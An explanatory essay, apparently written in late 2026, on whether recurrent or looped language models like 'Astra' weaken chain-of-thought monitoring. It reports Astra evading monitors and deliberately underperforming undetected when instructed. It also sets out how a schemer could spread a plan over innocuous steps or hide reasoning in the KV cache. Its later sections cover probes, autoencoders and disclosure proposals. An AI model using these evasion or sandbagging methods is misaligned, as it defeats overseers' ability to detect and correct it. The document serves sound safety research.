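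With two loops, the model's depth stays within the range of existing models. Redwood Research found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if a closed one exceeded 34,000. Six loops would still keep the model below 34,000. With 32 loops, it would be almost ten times as deep as any of those open models, and with 1,000 continuous thoughts, it would be about 300 times as deep.

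Nobody knows how deep a model must be before a long plan fits inside it, and published views differ widely. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written the day after the first news report about Astra, discusses Fabien Roger's view, which counts a model as relying mainly on text if no hidden path is longer than 100,000 operations. Roger estimates that one pass of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, takes about 400 operations. At that rate, the 60-layer model would use about 250 per pass and could loop 400 times before exceeding the limit. The 32 loops in the table would take 8,000 operations, well within the limit, while the thousand thoughts would take 250,000, which exceeds it.

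Geoffrey Irving drew a much harsher conclusion after putting the question to experts in circuit complexity. In their view, a limit on depth rules out very little unless it is very low, and Irving called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". If this means hundreds of layers, as the analysis assumes, a model with two loops already has that depth. Both views can be true, because Roger was defining when a model still reasons in text, while Irving was asking what a depth limit proves. A model can therefore count as a text reasoner by Roger's standard even if its limited depth guarantees almost nothing by Irving's.

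Frontier models may never use 32 loops. Loop counts have fallen as looped models have grown, according to a literature summary by Anthropic's Fable model that is cited in the analysis. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops, Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two. However, a developer can save compute by training a looped model with few loops and adding more later with a little extra training, whereas additional ordinary layers slow down training from the start. If large loop counts work well, a looped model should therefore reach 10,000 operations long before an ordinary one does, according to the analysis. The 60-layer model would need 40 loops to reach that number.

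### How a few loops can add up

The depths the table gives for loops assume that a new token can't use results from another token's late loops in its own early loops. In autumn 2026, critics of the reassurances about Astra pointed out that whether this is true depends on how the model stores its KV cache.

In the simplest looped design, every loop has its own slot in the cache. Loop 1 of a new token reads what loop 1 stored for earlier tokens, loop 2 reads what loop 2 stored, and so on. With ten loops per token, a hidden chain of computation can therefore be at most ten loops long, however much text the model writes.

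Ten slots take up ten times as much memory as one, so developers have a reason to reuse them. Geiping and colleagues tried this with Huginn. With *k* slots, loop *i* reads and writes slot *i* mod *k* (the remainder when *i* is divided by *k*), so later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. This did no visible harm to the model's conversation skills. With four slots, it scored 5.86 on the MT-Bench test, compared with 5.63 in the standard setting.

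With ten loops and five slots, the cache works like this:

| Slot | Loops that write to it | What the next token finds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, then 6 | Result of loop 6 |
| 2 | 2, then 7 | Result of loop 7 |
| 3 | 3, then 8 | Result of loop 8 |
| 4 | 4, then 9 | Result of loop 9 |
| 0 | 5, then 10 | Result of loop 10 |

When the model writes, it finishes all ten loops for one token before it begins the next. Loop 1 of the next token then looks in slot 1 and finds a result from loop 6, which already has five full loops of work behind it. The new token can build on that result for five more loops, until its own loop 6 overwrites slot 1 for the token after it. So each token adds five loops to the chain, and the last one can use all ten. Over *T* tokens, the longest chain is

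5(*T* − 1) + 10 loops

For 1,000 tokens, this comes to 5,005 loops instead of ten. If the 60-layer model worked this way, its depth would be about 25.8 million, five times the figure for 1,000 continuous thoughts.

With this kind of sharing, writing "um" would help the model with the fifty closed boxes. Suppose each loop can follow three links. With ten loops, the model can follow 30 links on the first token and 15 more on each further token. It could write "um" twice and then give the right answer, without showing the reader any of the boxes.

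Cache sharing lengthens the chain only when an early loop reads a result that a later loop stored for an earlier token. If the later loops reused the entries that loop 1 had stored, they would read only shallow results, and the chain would stay at ten loops. If every loop always read the deepest result stored for each earlier token, each new token would add nine loops to the chain rather than five.

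The path also exists only when the model processes tokens one at a time. Software normally processes a prompt all at once, running loop 1 for every token before running loop 6 for any of them, so no results from later loops are available when loop 1 runs. This kind of sharing is therefore a less likely explanation for Astra's scores on LatentMathBench, where the prompt contains the whole calculation, unless OpenAI's software processes prompts differently.

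No public evidence shows that Astra shares its cache in this way. Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth would rule out such sharing only if the figure covers a whole answer and not just one token.

### What a design permits and what training produces

A model has to learn to use the paths through its network, and two models with the same depth can differ completely in what they have learned. UChicago Computer Science's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely at multiplication after standard training. When the researchers added a second training signal that rewarded the model for keeping track of the running sums, it got 99% of the answers right with the same two layers, so the depth had been sufficient.

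Planning requires more than multiplication does. The model has to think of possible actions, predict where each one leads and discard the bad ones, all without writing anything down. It then has to keep the chosen plan intact while it works on the task its user can see, and return to the plan at the right moment, perhaps thousands of tokens later. Depth alone doesn't give a model these skills, though some plans are impossible without enough of it.

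So far, models have learned to use much less hidden depth than their designs allow, as the tests of the full-bandwidth transformer showed. Geiping and colleagues added cache sharing to Huginn only after training. During training, the model processed all positions in a text together, so it wasn't trained to pass late results to early loops. A developer who wanted to train a model to do this would have to process tokens in sequence, or approximate that with repeated passes, and would lose some of the speed that makes looping attractive.

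A developer might also teach hidden planning without intending to. Companies train agents on long tasks where planning helps, and a model that can plan without writing uses fewer tokens. The model could then use the skill for other purposes.

Redwood Research expects models with a lot of hidden reasoning ability to stop writing down misaligned thoughts more easily than current models would. Ordinary development already puts some pressure on models not to write such thoughts. Training a model to give acceptable final answers can also make its chain of thought look more acceptable, and developers who change their training whenever a monitor finds something bad may end up selecting for models that don't write it. A model that can plan in its hidden states can leave a misaligned plan out of its chain of thought without planning any less, while a model that needs its chain of thought to plan cannot.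 No experiment has yet tested this prediction by comparing the two kinds of model at scale.

### Astra's answers to strategic questions

The no-CoT tests of Astra included two sets of questions on strategic scheming. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the follow-up to *Think Fast*, reports these scores, in percent:

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric answers | 106 | 68 | 92 |
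| Open-ended answers | 97 | 36 | 85 |

These are large gains on a subject close to planning. But the follow-up gives only the names, sizes and scores of the two tests, with no sample questions, so it is unclear whether a typical question requires a plan with many dependent steps or one good judgement about what someone in a given position would do.

The larger gain, on the open-ended questions, is less reliable evidence of hidden reasoning because the model writes more than one token there and could use the first ones as notes. The numeric test rules this out, but GPT-5.5 already got two thirds of it right.

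In the numeric results, adding ten filler tokens to the prompt lowered Astra's score by 14 points, while adding 500 lowered it by about four, which is within the margin of error. Extra positions shouldn't interrupt a chain of hidden reasoning, so the 14-point drop suggests that the score depends partly on the prompt's layout and is therefore an unreliable measure of how far ahead the model can think.

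Astra did less impressively on Tower of London, a puzzle that involves finding a sequence of moves to rearrange coloured balls on pegs. Each move changes which moves are possible next, so the puzzle is a small planning problem. Astra solved far more of the puzzles than GPT-5.5, but its time horizon on them was only 17 seconds. It seems much better at answering questions about strategy than at working out a sequence of moves.

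Both strategic tests also measure ability alone. A model that answers questions about scheming correctly when someone asks has shown no inclination to scheme.

### Does a long plan need one long thought?

Redwood Research says some harmful acts seem to require a lot of serial thinking, such as starting an unauthorised deployment inside the company, performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. A model can consider many strategies in parallel, but Redwood argues that it must eventually develop one, find its weaknesses and revise it, and that each revision depends on the one before.

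The examples probably differ a good deal in how much reasoning they require. Performing well in training may need only the short inference that good behaviour now leads to deployment later. After that, the model just has to behave well, which training rewards anyway. Defeating a company's security over several weeks would take far more reasoning, because people would react and the model would have to adapt.

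Even a long scheme might not need long unbroken thought. For example, a chess player who secretly wants to lose, slowly enough that nobody notices, can look on each turn for a move that is slightly bad but easy to justify, without planning forty moves ahead. The board shows the result of all the earlier moves, so the player can start afresh each turn and needs to remember only the aim. If the player has to explain every move, it can truthfully say "this brings out my knight" without revealing that aim.

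A language model working as an agent is in a similar position. It acts, sees the result and acts again, often hundreds of times in one job. If it can work out a suitable next step within a single pass, it can do so at every token, while files, messages and test results preserve its progress. Its notes may be exactly what the visible task requires and also serve another purpose. Even an overseer who read every word would then have to infer that purpose from a pattern of small choices.

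This strategy has limits because the short pieces of thought have to connect. An ordinary transformer can build further on a conclusion from its top layers only if it puts the conclusion into text, stores it in some other memory or acts on it in a way that leaves a trace.

The chess player doesn't need such links because a well-chosen bad move depends only on the current position. Suppose the player sets a trap on move 10 that works only if they remember on move 30 why one pawn must not move. They must either work out the idea again from the board or leave themselves a note. The more the later steps depend on earlier reasoning, the more the note has to contain and the harder it is to disguise. Continuous thoughts, stored hidden states and the shared cache would all weaken this constraint because they can preserve the reason for a move as well as the move itself.

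Mistakes also compound. Astra's 80% horizon was about a minute and a half, so ten pieces of a plan, each that long, amount to 15 minutes of human work. If each piece succeeds 80% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. At 99% per piece, even a hundred pieces would all succeed 37% of the time, so a modest gain in reliability could matter more than a much longer horizon.

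The calculation is crude because models tend to fail on particular kinds of problem rather than at random, and an agent can notice some errors when an action goes wrong. But a schemer is less free to correct errors than an honest agent, since a failed step may attract attention and writing out a careful check would reveal the plan.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gave two reasons why monitoring works: transformers have to write down difficult reasoning, and models struggle to keep information out of their text even when told to. The second reason, which made innocent-looking notes hard to produce, has weakened. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra followed an instruction about its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also found that this control declined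 significantly over longer stretches of reasoning, which a long plan would need.

OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but not on tasks for which it needed long written reasoning. This is the best available evidence that the need to write out reasoning still protects against the most demanding kinds of hidden planning in a leading model. That need offers no protection against schemes that consist of many easy steps.

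Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's even when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains, which leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and says the gap mostly closes when the two models write at similar length. On certain tests, some of the gap remained even at similar length, because Astra gave plausible independent reasons for answers that something else had influenced. Those reasons look innocent, though OpenAI does not present them as deliberate deception.

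### Is an hour of unseen work enough?

The follow-up to *Think Fast* put Astra's no-CoT horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes and at most an hour. Commenters disagreed about what a model could do in that time. One thought that even four minutes was more than enough for a person to ask whether they wanted to escape and to look for harmless-seeming first steps, and added that a model could repeat such thinking any number of times during a long task.

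Another reader replied that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough for real long-term planning, for evading good monitors or for a model to copy itself out of the company's control. The reader said this held only if AI companies were moderately competent and the measured horizons were not the result of a model underperforming on purpose. The reader doubted both conditions and was more worried about the trend than about Astra itself.

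The two are partly about different things. The first describes forming an intention and choosing a next step, which could plausibly fit into a few minutes of thought, while the second describes a complete plan that still works against competent opponents. Whether such intentions and steps add up to a complete plan depends on how well they connect.

Minutes may also be the wrong unit, because Astra's horizon varies widely from one kind of task to another. The AI Security Institute's figure of about 30 minutes comes from competition maths, where a model can do much of the work in parallel. On made-up questions with a chain of facts to look up, Astra managed only four or five links. If planning resembles those chains or Tower of London more than maths, "an hour of unseen work" greatly overstates what Astra could plan.

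*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* considers how deep a model would have to be to form a robust strategy against oversight. Its author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough, but thinks that ten or twenty times might be. The Hugging Face incident persuaded the author that a model needs less hidden reasoning than it had seemed, because it doesn't need a full plan at the start if an early success gives it more time to think unobserved. The depth figures are guesses, and the author notes that extra loops probably help less than the same number of new layers.

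On this evidence, Astra can probably work out a short deceptive step without writing it down, but it has not been shown to work out a long campaign that way. Even a model ten times as deep might be unable to do so if its training had not taught it how.

### What becomes of the claim that a model can't scheme

The old claim of inability, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it, was that the architecture of an ordinary transformer forces sufficiently long serial reasoning to pass through the chain of thought. Anyone who accepted that dangerous plans require reasoning that long could apply the claim to any ordinary transformer without testing that particular model.

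With looping and hidden feedback, the question becomes how much a particular model can work out unseen compared with how much unseen work a particular harmful plan requires. The model is unable to carry out the plan in secret only if the plan requires more unseen work than the model can do. The words "sufficiently long" always implied this comparison, but for years the gap between the two amounts looked so wide that exact figures hardly mattered.

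Pachocki similarly says that chain-of-thought monitoring can show developers the part of a model's ability that comes from written reasoning, but that there is no reason to expect it to reveal misaligned tendencies that don't use that reasoning. Monitoring therefore covers a smaller part of a model's ability when the model can do more without writing.

A model's depth sets an upper limit on the first quantity, and tests can estimate its actual value. The limit is informative for a model with two loops and separate cache slots, but nearly useless for one with a thousand continuous thoughts, where any claim of inability has to rest on what the model has learned. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, called hidden reasoning ability a key risk factor for scheming and used immediate answers to maths problems as a proxy for that ability. The proxy is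 rough because the problems test maths rather than planning, and Greenblatt relied on Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long they would take a person.

Any such result also applies only to the model and configuration tested. More loops, a different rule for sharing the cache, or a prompt that allows parallel work could change it, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement for each version it deploys.

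Less is known about the second quantity, the amount of hidden reasoning a serious scheme takes. Nobody has measured it, and a plan made of easy steps may not have a single value. Developers who rely on a model being unable to do that much hidden reasoning therefore need a wide margin between what the model can do and what a scheme would take, and that margin can disappear quickly. The AI Security Institute estimated a maths horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, although contamination may have inflated the second figure. If a developer had trusted Sol because a dangerous plan would take five times its horizon, or 18 minutes, the same argument would have failed for Astra, whose estimated horizon is longer than that.

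## What could a developer show once the text bottleneck is in doubt?

A developer whose model may reason at length without writing could try to show that people can read its hidden states. It could also publish evidence of how much hidden reasoning the model can do and how often monitors still catch it misbehaving. OpenAI has a direct interest in such evidence because, according to Pachocki and colleagues, monitorability is a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They note that overseers can also monitor a model through its actions or activations.

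### Tools for reading hidden states

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes in a hidden state and estimates whether some property is present. To build one for deception, researchers would collect hidden states from honest and deceptive answers, label them, and train the probe to tell them apart. A probe can detect only the property it was trained on, and researchers must already know which examples have that property. For scheming, most of the examples would have to come from models that researchers had told or trained to deceive.

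The logit lens needs no labels. A model's final step turns a hidden state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to a hidden state from elsewhere, such as a middle layer or a continuous thought, and lists the most likely tokens. In the boxes example, "17" might top the list for a continuous thought that holds the result of the first three links. But a list of tokens is a poor description of anything more complicated, such as the reason for going to box 17.

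Natural language autoencoders turn a hidden state into several paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the rebuilt state accurate. If *h* is the original state, *r* the rebuilt one and *m* the average of all states, the score is

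score = 1 − (average of |*h* − *r*|²) / (average of |*h* − *m*|²)

Always guessing the average state would score 0, and a perfect guess would score 1. After a first stage of training on summaries written by Claude, the autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, they scored 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the autoencoder's description of its hidden state already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house". They rebuilt hidden states from both versions and added the difference to the model's own state. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The autoencoder had found a short, unwritten plan that affected what the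 model wrote.

The descriptions also revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions varied as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often when the researchers made the test conversations more realistic.

Some descriptions are false, however. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. According to Anthropic, such errors are hard to rule out because nobody knows what a hidden state encodes. Researchers therefore can't check a description directly and have to use the accuracy of the reconstruction as a test. This test is weak, because when researchers started an autoencoder for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from entirely implausible statements, it reached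 nearly the same accuracy, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

Anthropic used the autoencoders when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present them as a complement to other interpretability methods. Because the descriptions can contain invented details, the researchers often read them for themes and recurring claims, and check their conclusions by other means.

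Long hidden reasoning would probably be harder to read than the planned end of a couplet. Each description covers one token at one layer, so an overseer would need a thousand descriptions to follow a thousand continuous thoughts, and one false description could hide the step that mattered. The autoencoders were also trained on hidden states from Claude processing ordinary text, and a model that had learned to reason at length in its hidden states might use them quite differently.

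### Catching a hint in continuous thoughts

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested monitors on models that reason in continuous thoughts. They gave a model each question twice, once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". If the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, the model had relied on it. The monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer. The hints were always correct, because a monitor could easily tell that a model repeating a wrong hint had relied on it.

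They compared four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI with a decoder that learns to turn each thought back into a written step. At first, the models relied on hints to very different degrees, and a hint lowered CODI's maths score from 55.5% to 30.7%. They therefore trained all four models to use hints. CODI then scored 94.5% with a hint and 54.4% without.

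The next table scores monitors on datasets they were not trained on. Each score is the chance that the monitor rates a random case of reliance higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The text monitor is a language model trained to detect reliance. For the first model, it read only the answer. For the others, it read either the written reasoning or a logit-lens translation of the continuous thoughts. The probe read the hidden states at the answer.

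| How the model reasons | Maths, text | Maths, probe | Common sense, text | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

In maths, the monitors did almost as well on continuous thoughts as on written reasoning. Written reasoning helps a monitor in maths because a model that takes its answer from a hint tends to contradict its own working. On the original maths dataset, the answer disagreed with the last written calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it didn't. On common-sense questions, the model could write plausible support for the hinted answer, and a similar mismatch appeared in 26% of cases where it relied on the hint. When the researchers forced a mismatch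 by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The probe did best on common-sense questions with the model that answers immediately. That model has no separate reasoning steps, so the probe must have detected the hint's influence as the model answered. Detecting it then may be too late for an overseer who wants to stop a harmful plan before the model acts on it. Probes that read only the reasoning steps also worked on continuous thoughts in maths, but they generally scored lower on common-sense questions.

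Probes on the latent models also did poorly on unfamiliar common-sense questions. CODI's probe scored 0.17 lower than on the original dataset, and SIM-CoT's scored 0.25 lower, which left it close to guessing. The probe on the model with written reasoning lost only 0.05. This matters for detecting scheming, because real cases may look quite different from the examples a probe was trained on. SIM-CoT's decoder was meant to make the latent thoughts easier to read, but on common-sense questions it translated every thought into much the same phrase about "People".

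Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their setup, the task and the monitor's access to hidden states matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. This is good evidence that a monitor can still work when a small model uses a few continuous thoughts. But the researchers had taught the models to rely on hints, and nothing in training rewarded the models for hiding that they did so. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that training against a monitor can teach a model to disguise its written reasoning, and that probes are vulnerable to similar attacks.

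### Reading DiffusionGemma's drafts

DiffusionGemma is much larger, and the hidden inputs it passes between rounds are mixtures of word embeddings, which makes them unusually close to words. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels and colleagues tested whether people could read those mixtures. They let the model pass on only the eight most likely tokens at each position in one experiment, and only tokens with a probability above 3% in another. With either limit, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so everything it needed to pass on for those tests fitted into short weighted lists of tokens.

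The researchers then compared the lists with the finished text for 800 user prompts. They counted a token as explained if the same token, or one with a similar meaning, appeared in the finished text within ten positions of it. With the 3% threshold, they could explain more than 85% of the tokens even in the first round, so the model was mostly passing on early guesses at its answer. The lists of eight contained many unexplained tokens, especially in late rounds, when the model is often almost certain of one token and the other seven are probably noise. Engels and colleagues can't rule out that some of the unexplained tokens carry hidden reasoning.

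Some of the model's reasoning never reaches the finished text. In one task, it had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" wherever a term ended in 3. It sometimes drafted the 3 and used it to work out later terms before replacing it with "Gold". In another task, it had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining why. It drafted 9, worked through the explanation further down, and then changed the answer to 8. An overseer would need to see the drafts to follow the reasoning in either case.

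Engels and colleagues also ran OpenAI's monitoring tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests, most of which OpenAI has made public. A monitor's score is the share of relevant cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. DiffusionGemma and the corresponding ordinary Gemma model scored about the same. The comparison may overstate how well DiffusionGemma can be monitored, because its answers ran over many blocks and only finished text passes from one block to the next.

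Together, these results support treating most of DiffusionGemma's mixtures as readable. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its hidden inputs towards word embeddings, but a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only results, could make a model's hidden inputs far more opaque.

### A depth figure that outsiders can check

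A developer that can't read its model's hidden reasoning can still publish evidence of how much hidden reasoning the model could do. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared on 10 September, during the dispute over Astra, and sets out what companies could report. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood Research wants to include prototypes partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily early in its development.

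Companies would report the opaque serial depth of the deepest of these models in regular use, and of the ones their staff use most. They could give it as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same published method. A company might state that its deepest model is three times as deep as Gemma 3 27B, without revealing how many layers it has. Pachocki's statement about Astra has a similar form, but outsiders can't turn it into a number.

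An outside evaluator would verify the figures. Redwood thinks the evaluator might not need to see the architecture if it could interview employees and they could report false figures to it. This would protect trade secrets, but the check would depend on an employee noticing a false figure and reporting it.

Even a correct depth figure can leave out hidden communication. If agents share parts of their KV caches, they might exchange a lot of unreadable information while adding little to the longest chain of computation. Redwood therefore asks companies to disclose separately whether their agents share caches, hidden states or unreadable memories. Depth also doesn't measure what a model has learned to do with its layers.

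### Hidden ability compared with overall ability

Tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought fill part of that gap. Redwood suggests comparing the results with the model's overall ability, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Evaluators would work out how the two scores have usually risen together and check whether a new architecture or training method breaks the pattern.

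Suppose that a ten-point gain in overall ability has usually come with a ten-point gain in hidden ability, meaning what a model can do without a chain of thought. A new architecture that adds five points overall and fifteen in hidden ability would stand out. But if better pre-training adds fifteen points to both, the comparison shows nothing unusual, although hidden ability has grown just as much. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, since OpenAI's November study found that better pre-training does improve hidden ability. Companies would need to publish the level of hidden ability as well as its relation to overall ability.

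The results also depend on whether the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Redwood wants companies to train a model extensively on similar tasks before measuring its hidden ability, which should make it harder for the model to underperform. It would also rather test the most worrying skills, such as subverting oversight, than general problem-solving.

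### Stress tests of monitoring

Stress tests directly measure how well monitors work. In the basic version, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while a monitor reads its chain of thought and watches its actions. The harder it is for the model to complete the secret task without being caught, the more monitorable it is. Redwood suggests testing at several levels of effort, from simply telling the model to act covertly to training it to do so, because a model that fails when merely told may be holding back.

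Companies could also study real misbehaviour. They would check whether the chain of thought contains the model's decision to misbehave and its plan for doing so, and look for the largest reasoning steps missing from the text. This comes closest to measuring unverbalized planning in practice, though only in cases that someone has already discovered. In a more demanding version, auditors investigate a model that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, and have to work out what it does wrong, what motivates it and what triggers the misbehaviour.

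Redwood wants outside experts to see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish what they find, for example every six months. Companies could still withhold trade secrets from the public version.

A good result covers only the situations that the researchers tried. OpenAI made the same point about its alignment tests in a 9 September correction to Astra's system card, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A scheme that unfolds over weeks would also be hard to reproduce in a stress test. When researchers give a model a harmful goal, it skips part of the planning that a real schemer would have to do itself.

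### What have developers promised?

Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers publish monitorability results in their system cards and act on them. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or explain in the system card why it deployed a new architecture without a monitorable chain of thought. But Korbak and colleagues also warned against unconditional commitments. Rewarding a model for good reasoning steps, for instance, might improve its alignment considerably even if it made the chain of thought a less faithful record.

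The *Issue Brief* (January 2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, addresses architecture more directly. It recommends that developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods can provide similar insight, which the Forum thinks they cannot yet do. It gives the example of a developer turning down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. However, the brief says other considerations may override its recommendations, and it sets no limit on depth.

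Others want a stricter norm. Hashim describes the view that no company should weaken chain-of-thought monitoring even slightly to improve performance, because a first step makes later ones easier to justify.

OpenAI promised in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but, as Gizmodo notes, it did not explain how it might define that limit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close Astra is to the limit, or whether a later model has crossed it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Pachocki also argues that one company can't solve the problem alone, and calls for wider measures, including international coordination, to enforce commitments to formal safety standards.

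Redwood asks each company to publish a policy that would make such a promise easier to check. The policy would set out which architectures are a concern, what evidence would show that one of them doesn't harm monitoring, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance. Companies would also disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff they devote to these architectures.

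Governments have also begun to study the problem. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on interviews with experts. The institute says the report examines how robust today's oversight is to advances in AI capability and how that oversight could degrade. It covers auditing and investigation as well as monitoring, all of which would become harder if models left fewer readable records of their reasoning.

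The Korbak paper and the Forum's brief are recommendations, and OpenAI's limit is a promise by one company. None of them binds a developer to a particular architecture or a maximum depth.

### Objections to disclosure and limits

Redwood accepts that its proposal would require companies to share some intellectual property, but considers the public interest strong enough to justify it. A depth figure relative to an open model reveals little about how a company built its own model. The share of research that goes into recurrent designs is more sensitive, because it would show competitors which ideas the company considers promising. If a company disclosed that a deep recurrent model worked well, others might copy it. But secrecy can also encourage a race, since companies may act on rumours. Carroll feared this after the first report about Astra, and a verified depth figure published with the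 model might have prevented much of the confusion.

A strict limit on depth could block useful designs that turn out to be readable. If regulators had capped depth at twice that of the corresponding Gemma model, DiffusionGemma would have exceeded the cap unless its mixtures counted as readable, and Google could have shown they were readable only after building and studying the model. Redwood's proposal avoids this problem by letting a developer present evidence that a deep architecture doesn't reduce monitorability. But that evidence may come from a small prototype, and a larger model with more reinforcement learning may use the same hidden paths differently.

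The hardest objection to answer is that better pre-training and reinforcement learning are making written reasoning less useful to overseers whatever the architecture. A company that gave up looping might therefore sacrifice performance and still lose much of its ability to monitor its models somewhat later. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring, and OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought. But those methods aren't ready, so a delay would still be valuable. Changes in architecture can also add to the effect of better pre-training, so restraint on architecture becomes more useful if pre-training keeps improving.

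Training may reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models, whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. This is promising for models that have stopped writing informatively, but it strengthens only their propensity to write. A model that can plan in its hidden states could still leave the plan out of its chain of thought.
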